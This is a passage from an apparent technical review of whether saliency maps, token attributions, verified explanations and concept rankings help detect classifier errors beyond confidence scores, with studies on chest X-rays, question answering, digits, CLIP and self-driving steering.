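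Each finding has its own probability and threshold, and Chapagai and colleagues chose the thresholds on NIH images. The network flags a finding when its probability exceeds its threshold. The confidence baseline, which Chapagai and colleagues call the margin, is the distance between the finding's logit and the logit of the threshold. It isn't the gap between the two highest logits, which would mean little when one patient can have several findings. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital.

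The kinds of mistakes also changed between hospitals. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lung tissue) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still usually ranked Stanford patients with edema above those without it (AUROC 0.83), so the main problem was the threshold.

### Measuring whether a heatmap falls on the chest

Anatomical enrichment is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a uniform map gives 1. Dividing by area corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Without this correction, a uniform map would score 0.4 when the chest covered 40% of the image and 0.7 when it covered 70%, even if the network worked the same way.

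Chapagai and colleagues located the chest with a separate network that outlines the lungs and heart. They joined the outlines into one region and enlarged it slightly to include the low corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. On average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased lay inside the region. A hospital could therefore compute enrichment for a new patient without a diagnosis. But enrichment is a coarse measure, because a map that highlights the left lung can have high enrichment even if the disease is in the right lung.

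Chapagai and colleagues also ran a stricter test on 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had outlined. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16. When other radiologists marked one point for each finding, the point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. This test can't be used to detect errors because it requires knowing where the disease is.

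### Changes between hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues set three hypotheses before the analysis: enrichment for the same finding would fall at a new hospital, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones, and adding enrichment to confidence would improve error detection.

DenseNet-121's heatmaps concentrated on the chest at every hospital. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. Across all flags, the median barely changed from NIH to Stanford or Hanoi. But it fell for five of six individual findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none.

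The overall median didn't show these falls because the flags at each hospital covered different findings. Infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, made up 22% of DenseNet-121's NIH flags and had a low median enrichment of 1.44. The Stanford labels don't include infiltration, so the Stanford median had none of these low values, which helped to offset the falls in other findings.

ViT-B/16 behaved differently. Its median enrichment rose by 0.203 at Stanford, while in Hanoi it fell for four findings and rose for two. Enrichment changes when the hospital changes, so it might be useful for population-level alarms, but the change doesn't show whether predictions have become worse. DenseNet-121 ranked patients better in Hanoi than at NIH, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829 on the same ten findings, even though its maps had become less concentrated for four of them. Cleaner labels in Hanoi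 may explain some of the improvement.

### Correct and wrong flags

The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones. "Mirror agreement" measures how little the probability changes when the X-ray is flipped left to right. Chapagai and colleagues combined the scores in a logistic model, which they fitted on half of the NIH test patients and tested on the other half and at the other hospitals.

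| Network and hospital | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | The same, plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
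| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment identified wrong flags about as well as guessing, except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still worked better. Keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the largest margins would have lowered the share of wrong flags at the Hanoi hospitals from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment would have raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

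Adding enrichment to the other scores never raised AUROC by more than 0.005 in the table, and the 95% intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any hospital. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, it lowered AUROC by 0.023 because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong than other flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, so the model learned a small negative weight for enrichment (−0.071). In Hanoi, correct flags tended to have higher enrichment, and the negative weight pushed them down the ranking.

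Chapagai and colleagues then refitted the model with labels from Hanoi. The weight became positive (+0.348), but AUROC rose by only 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024). With 1,160 flags, the test can't rule out a small benefit from local fitting.

The reversal seen with Grad-CAM also appeared with LIME and SHAP. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per hospital, enrichment computed from DenseNet-121's LIME maps had an AUROC of 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi. With SHAP maps, the AUROC was 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi.

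Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within single findings, the median AUROC of DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so enrichment barely separated correct flags from wrong ones at either hospital. But it still differed between findings. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration in 195 X-rays, although only 58 patients had it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. The median enrichment of infiltration flags was 1.33, compared with 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart. Low enrichment therefore accompanied errors in Hanoi partly because it was typical of infiltration flags, which were mostly wrong. At NIH, infiltration was the most common finding, so low enrichment did not necessarily indicate errors there. A detector that already took the flagged finding into account would gain nothing from this relation.

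Label quality may also have contributed. The NIH labels come from software that extracted findings from radiology reports, whereas panels of radiologists labelled the other images. Some "wrong" NIH flags are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because DenseNet-121's enrichment was no better than guessing on the Stanford images, which also had panel labels. The images also differed in how they were taken. All the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, compared with 62% of the NIH test images.

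### What the total of a heatmap duplicates

For DenseNet-121, there is an exact relation between the heatmap and the confidence score. The network's last layers produce a grid of H × W cells, with a value A_k(u,v) for each channel k in the cell at position (u,v). The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight w_kc for class c, adds the results and then adds a constant b_c, the bias:

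z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_kc · (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} A_k(u,v)

A class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately, without averaging:

M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u,v)

Adding up all the cells gives

Σ_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc Σ_{u,v} A_k(u,v) = HW (z_c − b_c)

So the map's total is the number of cells times the difference between the logit and the bias. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of z_c with respect to A_k(u,v), which is w_kc / HW in every cell. This gives the same map up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM then sets the negative cells to zero.

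The identity fixes the total evidence but not its position. In a 2 × 2 grid with no bias and a logit of 1, the four cells must sum to 4. If the chest covers two of the cells, enrichment is 2 when all 4 units are in one chest cell, 1 when each cell has 1 unit, and 0 when all 4 units are in a cell outside the chest. The logit is 1 in all three cases, so enrichment could carry information that the logit lacks.

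The measurements agree with this, since the correlation between enrichment and margin for flagged findings stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. Enrichment therefore did not fail by duplicating the margin. It more likely failed because a false flag arises when the network detects strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had enrichment below 1. This fits Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition, under which a statistic adds nothing if it is unrelated to correctness among cases with the same output. ViT-B/16 has no averaging step, so the identity does not apply to it, but enrichment added almost nothing there either.

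### Missed findings

When a network doesn't flag a finding, it may have missed a disease. For these decisions, DenseNet-121's enrichment had AUROCs of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 are informative, because reversing the score gives 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779. Maps for missed diseases were more concentrated than maps for findings that were truly absent.

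Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network detected evidence of the disease in the chest, but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin also identifies near misses, since their scores lie just below the threshold, and it had AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. Adding enrichment to the model fitted at NIH raised AUROC by at most 0.002 for DenseNet-121 and 0.008 for ViT-B/16.

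Refitting with labels from each new hospital produced larger gains. AUROC rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. All three intervals exclude zero. In DenseNet-121's model, the weight on enrichment was close to zero at NIH (−0.01), but after refitting it was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to fit those weights.

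Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such labels to reset the thresholds and confidence scores instead. The gains at Stanford may partly reflect bad thresholds. The margin measures distance from a threshold, and for edema the threshold was so high that DenseNet-121 missed nearly every case. The refitted model used one margin weight for all findings, so it could not correct each threshold separately, and enrichment may have compensated for some of that error. Repeating the comparison after resetting the thresholds would test this explanation.

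The study has other limits. Enrichment is only one summary of a heatmap, and Chapagai and colleagues did not test attribution methods designed for transformers. Some findings were rare, with only 16 cases of collapsed lung at Stanford. The team added the refitted models and the single-finding analyses after the planned tests, so those results are exploratory. They also did not test how radiologists use the maps. A radiologist can judge whether the highlighted area looks diseased, which enrichment does not measure.

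### Stability on smartphone photographs

Confidence scores can also become less reliable in new settings. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier mainly on images from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments used by skin specialists. When the classifier was tested on smartphone photographs, the AUROC of confidence for detecting errors fell from 0.818 to 0.695. On another dataset, confidence distinguished diagnoses missing from the training classes from familiar ones only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.502).

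Average heatmap stability barely changed on the smartphone photographs, although the classifier became much less accurate. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. The average stability of its heatmaps under small image changes was 0.751 on the original type of image and 0.744 on the photographs. Shakir and colleagues measured stability on only 16 images of each type, and the values varied widely, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change. It also doesn't test whether heatmaps are less stable for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

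### Studies that link heatmaps to errors

Some medical studies do report different heatmaps for correct and wrong predictions. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three networks to detect lung cancer on CT scans. In every wrong prediction, the areas that LIME highlighted lay mostly outside the lungs, while correct predictions relied mainly on areas inside them. Enrichment would be a good detector if this pattern were general, but each network made fewer than ten errors, because the test set was small and accuracy was between 93.75% and 98.61%. Poudel and Veksler do not report how many correct predictions had maps mostly outside the lungs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They also did not compare the maps with confidence scores.

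Location also mattered in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, which describes a network that outlines lesions on MRI scans. Across 47 patients, the network's outline tended to be more accurate when a larger share of the attribution fell inside the true lesion (rank correlation 0.405). A hospital could not use this share to detect errors in new patients, because computing it requires the true outline, which would already let the hospital measure the error directly.

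Other studies measured how spread out the heatmap was, but they disagree about whether more or less spread signals an unreliable prediction. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports the more intuitive result, that attention maps were more spread out when the network was wrong. Their entropy, a measure of spread scaled here from 0 to 1, averaged 0.44 for correct predictions and 0.79 for wrong ones. But entropy had a correlation of −0.91 with confidence, so it may have added little information beyond the confidence score. The paper also doesn't test the difference for significance, because the 3,205 images came from only 16 patients.

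In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) found the opposite relation between spread and uncertainty. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Their version adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cut-off, so a larger set means more uncertainty. They choose the cut-off on labelled images so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on similar images. With a suitable cut-off, a classifier that gives "liver" a probability of 0.95 might return only "liver", while one that gives "left kidney" 0.55 and "spleen" 0.40 might return both.

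Octadion and colleagues' network identified 11 types of organ on abdominal CT images. In a sample of 1,000, Grad-CAM maps tended to be more concentrated when the prediction set was larger (the rank correlation between set size and saliency entropy was −0.303). They suggest that the network focuses on an ambiguous detail, such as the boundary between two organs, when its prediction is uncertain.

The difference in entropy was small. Images with one answer averaged 15.37 bits and those with several averaged 15.16, out of a maximum of 15.6 for a 224 × 224 pixel map. These values correspond to attribution spread evenly over about 84% and 73% of the image. The original images were only 28 × 28 pixels, which limits the detail a map could reflect.

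The type of organ may also explain the correlation. The network recognised lungs and livers almost perfectly but often confused the left kidney with the right kidney or the spleen. If large organs produce broader heatmaps, entropy would fall as uncertainty rose even if the network never focused on ambiguous details. A comparison within each organ could separate these explanations. Set size comes from the softmax probabilities, so the correlation relates heatmaps to the network's own uncertainty. It doesn't test whether heatmaps reveal errors that confidence scores miss.

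Few medical studies measure how much a heatmap adds to a confidence score. Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence on a single chest X-ray dataset and reported marginal gains, according to Chapagai and colleagues.

In *TrustNet*, Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement for a network that detects strokes on CT images. They run the network 20 times, each time with a few randomly chosen units switched off, then average the probabilities and set aside the most uncertain predictions. For the remaining images, they compute the mean intensity of the Grad-CAM map, which is high when the map is bright over much of the image. If the mean intensity exceeds a threshold, they reverse the network's answer.

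On their own images, accuracy rose from 96.5% to 98.41% after the uncertainty step and to 98.94% after the heatmap step. The second rise amounts to one more correct image, 187 out of 189 instead of 186. On a public dataset, the heatmap step raised accuracy from 97.09% to 98.3%.

A hospital may not be able to use this rule on new patients. The threshold is the highest intensity among correct stroke predictions or the highest among correct normal predictions, whichever is lower. If these are 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, and applying the rule to every image would reverse a correct normal prediction with an intensity of 0.5. Inamdar and colleagues say the rule applies to misclassified images, but identifying those requires the true diagnosis.

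Both improvements also came from tests that split the data by image, so scans of the same patient could appear in both training and testing. When Inamdar and colleagues split their own data by patient, the uncertainty step raised accuracy from 88.5% to 94.67%. None of the remaining errors met the heatmap threshold, and accuracy stayed at 94.67%.

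## Error predictors trained on explanation features

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each heatmap to a single number. An error predictor can instead take dozens of explanation features and learn from labelled examples which accompany mistakes. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tried this on language models applied to unfamiliar kinds of text.

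Their question-answering model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained it to pick answers out of passages using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and then tested it on three other sets. TriviaQA takes its passages from web pages, and many HotpotQA questions need several steps of reasoning. In SQuAD-Adversarial, each passage has an added distractor sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. For example, if the question were "Who designed the bridge in Lyon?", the distractor might name the designer of a bridge in Porto.

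### From token attributions to features

On text, LIME hides random sets of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of image patches, and it gives each token i an attribution φ_i. Ye and Durrett then label each token with its segment (question, passage or answer) and its part of speech. For each property v, they add up the attributions of all tokens that have it:

F(v) = Σ φ_i, over the tokens i with property v

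Suppose the attributions in the bridge question are 0.05 for "who", 0.10 each for "designed" and "bridge", 0.30 for "Lyon" and zero for the other words. The feature for proper nouns in the question is then 0.30, and the feature for the whole question is 0.55. If the model had not used "Lyon", the proper-noun feature would be near zero, and the model could easily have taken its answer from the sentence about Porto.

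There are 78 of these features, one for each of the three segments and one for each pairing of a segment with one of 25 parts of speech (3 + 3 × 25). A random forest, which averages the votes of several hundred decision trees, receives them along with 78 features that describe the same properties without attributions. It also receives the probabilities of the five most likely answers and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The forest is trained on 500 questions from the new set, each labeled by whether RoBERTa answered it correctly, and its output replaces RoBERTa's confidence. Ye and Durrett call the forest a calibrator, although it is used to detect failures.

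### Attributions or parts of speech

The forest receives many features besides attributions, so Ye and Durrett also trained forests on subsets of the features. Each column in the table adds features to the one before it.

| Test set | Top probability | Forest on probabilities and lengths | With word properties | With LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
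| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 59.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.0 |

The first three rows give F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over all levels of coverage. The last two rows give AUROC in percent for a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. For these two datasets, the forest's second column uses only class probabilities, and the word properties include whether a word appears in both sentences.

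Attributions improved error prediction on all five datasets, but by very different amounts. On SQuAD-Adversarial, word properties alone added almost nothing, while attributions added a further 6.4 points and raised the forest's accuracy at predicting whether an answer was correct from 63.6% to 70.3%. F1 on the quarter of questions with answers rated most reliable rose from 82.9 to 92.3. The most important feature was attribution to proper nouns in the question, which makes sense because the distractors usually contain the wrong names. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where no one had deliberately induced the errors, attributions added 1.1 and 1.6 points, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

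On QNLI, nearly all the improvement came from the word properties. RoBERTa answered only 50.5% of these two-way questions correctly, so its confidence was of little use. Knowing that the model is wrong on a two-way question also reveals the right answer, so the forest could learn the task itself from word overlap. Adding attributions then raised accuracy from 74.0% to 75.0%.

The ablation shows that attributions add something to confidence and word properties. But none of the forests used attributions without the linguistic labels, so the gains are little evidence for the value of saliency entropy or any other statistic that ignores what the words are. The gains may also come from LIME's runs of RoBERTa on 2,048 altered versions of each question, which the baselines had no access to. Kalita and Singh found that altered copies are informative when something, such as a distractor, has distorted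 the input. Giving a forest RoBERTa's average confidence over the 2,048 versions would show whether the location of the attribution mattered or only the extra runs.

### The cost in labelled target data

The forest needs labels from the new domain, though not many. On SQuAD-Adversarial, it scored 78.7 with 100 labelled questions, 82.7 with 300 and 83.9 with 500. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, 100 labels were enough for it to beat RoBERTa's own probability by 0.5 and 0.8 points, while the forests without attributions did worse than that probability.

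For someone who can change the model, fine-tuning is a better use of the labels on most of these sets. Fine-tuning the SQuAD model on the same 500 questions and then using its ordinary confidence gave 92.7 on SQuAD-Adversarial and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the forest, and it also improved the answers. The forest did better only on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6. The forest is therefore most useful when a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights private, although 2,048 queries per question would be expensive if the company charges for each one.

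Reusing a forest in another domain would reduce the labeling needed there. A forest trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, and one trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA. Both beat RoBERTa's probability, but forests that used only probabilities and lengths transferred nearly as well, at 76.7 and 77.0. A forest trained on SQuAD-Adversarial scored only 72.9 on TriviaQA, 3.8 points below RoBERTa's probability. The enrichment weights that Chapagai and colleagues fitted at one hospital failed at another in much the same way.

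The forest transferred better to the distractors in a second experiment. Ye and Durrett trained it on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adversarial. It scored 91.7, compared with 85.1 without attributions and 85.0 for RoBERTa's probability. This training set had four times as many labels as before and included familiar questions as well as unfamiliar ones. Either change could explain the improvement.

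### Later error predictors

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated the MRPC test with attributions from a network that predicts them directly. The error predictor was more accurate with these than with attributions from a slower, sampling-based version of SHAP. Predicting attributions directly could also eliminate most of the model runs needed to compute them. But the test compares two sets of attributions, so it doesn't measure how much attributions improve error prediction beyond confidence scores.

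In *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) trained error predictors for a system that classifies network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Its classifier consists of decision trees, for which exact SHAP values are quick to compute. One predictor received the classifier's input and SHAP values, and another received the input and class probabilities. On two datasets, the trained predictors consistently beat the probability margin and entropy. Since the predictor without SHAP values also beat these measures, much of the benefit may come from training on labelled errors rather than from explanations.

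Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) report a larger gain in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to predict kidney injury in 300 hospital patients and list the five features that mattered most. They compared its list with the SHAP values of XGBoost, a decision-tree model trained for the task. An error predictor that used the disagreement between the two identified Qwen's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's stated confidence.

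Qwen's stated confidence is a weak baseline because it was about 0.94 for nearly every patient. The error predictor also received XGBoost's confidence, which helps predict Qwen's errors even without attributions. Qwen was right for 54% of patients when XGBoost's confidence was low, 74% when it was moderate and 65% when it was high. Ranking patients by these three bands alone would give an AUROC of about 0.58. XGBoost's exact confidence values could give a higher AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the error predictor's performance comes from attribution disagreement.

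Error predictors that don't use explanations have become harder to beat. *Pinocchio* (2026) is a small model that takes a question and a language model's answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.88, against 0.65 for the answering models' stated confidence. It also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question, so it wasn't only recognising hard questions. *MetaErr* (2026) applies the same idea to images, training a second network on the images and a record of the first network's mistakes. Ye and Durrett's baseline used only the types of word a text contained. A current test of attribution features, including those from language models' attribution graphs, would need to compare them with a predictor that uses the full input and answer.

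### Explanations that provably fix a prediction

A verified explanation comes with a proof, whereas LIME estimates which parts of an input mattered. The size of a verified explanation may be a warning sign that the prediction is unreliable. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes such explanations with a system called VeriX+.

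Let A be a set of pixels in an image x, and let B contain all the other pixels. A is a verified explanation if the network f gives the same label to every altered image x′ that satisfies two conditions:

x′_i = x_i for every pixel i in A, and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i in B

The label cannot change as long as the pixels in A stay fixed and no other pixel's brightness changes by more than ε, which was 5% of the brightness range for handwritten digits. The explanation is minimal if moving any one pixel from A to B would break this guarantee. A minimal set need not be the smallest possible. Finding the smallest is generally intractable, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves for a common type of network.

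The basic procedure, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also describes, starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. To choose the order, VeriX+ computes how low the predicted class's logit could fall if each pixel varied alone, then starts with the pixels that could lower it least. For each pixel, a solver searches for a combination of permitted changes to that pixel and those already freed that would change the predicted class. If the solver proves that none exists, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, the pixel is fixed again and included in the explanation.

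To save time, VeriX+ tests large batches of pixels and splits a batch only when the test fails. It also checks the most probable rival classes first. These changes and the new order cut the average time per image from 439 seconds to 42 for a small digit-recognition network.

### Why explanation size follows the margin

A linear classifier with two classes shows the connection. Its margin is γ = Σ w_i x_i + b, where w_i is the weight of pixel i and b is a constant. Changing pixel i by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε|w_i|, so the label is safe exactly when

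ε Σ |w_i| < γ, with the sum over the free pixels

With ten pixels of weight 1 and an ε of 0.05, a margin of 0.32 allows six free pixels and leaves four in the explanation. A margin of 0.12 allows two and leaves eight. Explanation size in this classifier is the margin expressed as a number of pixels, so it can't add any information to the confidence score.

A neural network differs because its sensitivity to each pixel varies between images. If the weights near another image were 2 instead of 1, the same margin of 0.32 would allow three free pixels and leave seven in the explanation. Explanation size therefore depends on both the margin and how much small changes affect the output. Kalita and Singh measured a related effect using mild alterations. Among ordinary images with similar margins, it barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones. VeriX+ considers the worst permitted change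 rather than a typical one, so the two measurements may disagree.

### Wrong digits and unfamiliar images

Wrong predictions had larger explanations than correct ones. For a small network that reads 28 × 28 pixel digits, explanations averaged 399 pixels for wrong predictions and 177 for correct ones. However, these sizes varied with the input and the network. When Wu and colleagues altered the digits with adversarial attacks, explanations for correct predictions averaged 466 pixels, so a threshold set on ordinary digits would have flagged many correct predictions. For a version of the network trained to resist such attacks, explanations averaged 311 pixels for wrong predictions and 128 for correct ones.

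To test error detection, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions each for digits and traffic signs. Explanation size alone was competitive with maximum confidence on both. They then gave both measures to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case according to the most similar training cases. It correctly classified 82% of held-out digit predictions and 73% of traffic-sign predictions as right or wrong, where guessing would give 50%. They don't report a comparable accuracy for confidence alone, so it is unclear how much explanation size added.

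Using equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions also makes the detector look more practical than it is. The small digit network misclassifies about 6% of images. If the detector's 82% accuracy applied equally to correct and wrong predictions, it would catch about 490 errors in 10,000 digits and raise about 1,700 false alarms.

Explanation size did better on OOD images. Wu and colleagues tested a digit network on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to grey and cropped to digit size. Explanation size separated them from digits with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.93, both higher than those for maximum confidence. But these images look nothing like digits, and the study did not compare size with a dedicated OOD detector such as Mahalanobis distance. Pixel values may also have contributed to the separation. When VeriX+ is given the valid brightness range, it keeps altered pixels within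 it, so a black pixel can only become brighter, while a grey one can become brighter or darker. Digits are mostly black, so photographs leave more room for changes that flip the label, even at the same margin.

A different definition of explanation reverses the relation between explanation size and errors. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced as many pixels as possible with an average value while keeping the network's probability for its predicted class above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the sets of remaining pixels were consistently smaller for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Low confidence cannot explain this, because it should make the sets larger.

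VeriX+ measures how well a prediction withstands small changes everywhere in the input, and wrong predictions tend to withstand them less well. Carter and colleagues measured how small a portion of the image could support the prediction alone, and a few misleading pixels can be enough to cause a mistake. Their measure might add more information to confidence scores than the VeriX+ measure does, since it contradicts what confidence would predict. However, they compared the average sizes of these portions and did not build an error detector.

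VeriX+ is limited mainly by the size of the networks it can handle. One of its digit networks had two hidden layers of ten units each. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the VeriX method failed to produce explanations in most image tests on networks with 200 units per layer. VeriX+ also keeps a pixel in the explanation if the solver can't decide in time whether freeing it is safe, so a large explanation may only mean that the problem was hard to solve. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines explanations by what a given solver can establish, even if they are larger than necessary. *FAME* (2026), which could make larger tests possible, compares its explanations with those of VeriX+ on size and running time but doesn't test whether size predicts errors.

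### Ranking concepts

People may find a list of pixels hard to interpret. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) instead uses short descriptions such as "humps on back". Its method, ORCA, works with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with class names. A softmax turns the match scores into probabilities, and the highest is the MSP.

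ORCA gives each class K descriptions, some of them written by a language model. It ranks the descriptions of all classes by how well they match the image and keeps the top K. In the simple version, the predicted class is the one with the most descriptions in this list, and confidence is its share of the list. If K is 4 and the list contains three camel descriptions and one horse description, the prediction is "camel" with a confidence of 0.75. A second version gives more weight to higher ranks, so camel's confidence is 0.77 if the horse description ranks third and 0.66 if it ranks first.

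The paper reports that ORCA cut the false-positive rate (FPR95) by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 9 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, compared with MSP from class names. The table gives the results for one CLIP network.

| Method | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy | EuroSAT AUROC | EuroSAT FPR95 | EuroSAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, MSP | 0.794 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 0.764 | 80.2% | 41.1% |
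| Average over descriptions, MSP | 0.808 | 71.3% | 63.2% | 0.739 | 77.5% | 48.5% |
| ORCA, simple | 0.808 | 69.2% | 63.0% | 0.762 | 77.8% | 49.7% |
| ORCA, weighted | 0.809 | 71.7% | 63.2% | 0.776 | 71.3% | 50.0% |

The two reported cuts in FPR95 come from different versions of ORCA. The weighted version lowered it by only 1.2 points on ImageNet, and the simple version lowered it by 2.4 points on EuroSAT. On another satellite dataset, the simple version had a worse FPR95 than MSP (86.3% against 80.4%). On ImageNet, averaging the descriptions and using MSP gave practically the same AUROC as ranking them, so most of the AUROC gain there came from using descriptions rather than ranking them.

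ORCA also changes the predictions. On EuroSAT, it raised accuracy from 41.1% to 50.0%, so ORCA and MSP were evaluated on different sets of mistakes. A test of whether the concept score adds information to MSP would keep CLIP's original predictions and combine the two scores.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) soon reported better results without using concepts. Its method, TrustVLM, averages the features of 16 labelled images from each class to form a prototype. It then adds MSP to the similarity between a new image and the prototype of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, the average AUROC was 0.822 for MSP, 0.833 for ORCA and 0.877 for TrustVLM. Average FPR95 was 70.0%, 63.7% and 49.0%, respectively. TrustVLM does not change CLIP's predictions in this test, so its advantage over MSP reflects information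 that MSP lacks.

In a separate test on ten image sets, again including EuroSAT, prototype similarity alone was worse than MSP (0.772 against 0.822), but their sum reached 0.870. That sum used features from a separate vision network. With CLIP's own image features, it reached 0.847, about half the gain over MSP. *ViLU* (2025), which trains an error predictor for CLIP, likewise found that learned predictors detected mistakes better across 13 image sets.

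ORCA's remaining advantage is that a person can read the descriptions to see why a prediction looks doubtful, but *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests that these descriptions may mislead. In 40–50% of its comparisons, CLIP gave a concept a higher average score on images without it than on images with it. A high rank for "humps on back" is therefore weak evidence that CLIP has detected humps.

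TrustVLM needs labelled images, but one per class was enough to beat MSP, and the benefit levelled off after about four. Dong and colleagues found that the source of these images mattered on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the usual link between a bird and its background changes between training and test images. Prototypes built from training images gave only a small advantage over MSP, while prototypes from the test distribution raised AUROC from 0.767 to 0.798.

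## Heatmap monitors for self-driving cars

Unlike a classifier, a steering network has no built-in confidence score. DAVE-2, a small convolutional network from Nvidia that researchers often use for tests, takes one camera image and outputs one steering angle. It has no softmax, so it has no MSP or logit margin. Anyone who wants an uncertainty estimate has to add one, for example by training several networks and measuring how much their angles differ.

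It's also hard to say when a steering angle is wrong. Stocco and Calzana (2019) point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the best angle for a new scene is usually unknown, and that no particular deviation from it clearly counts as an error. One bad angle may do no harm if the next one corrects it, while a series of small errors can take the car off the road. Stocco and Calzana therefore define a failure as a collision or leaving the road, and a monitor has to warn of it some seconds earlier.

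### Predicting the steering error from a saliency map

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the error in the steering angle itself. They trained PilotNet, a steering network similar to DAVE-2, on 54,000 frames from a front camera. They then used a weakly trained version of the network to make a saliency map for each frame, because a well-trained version would have made too few errors to learn from.

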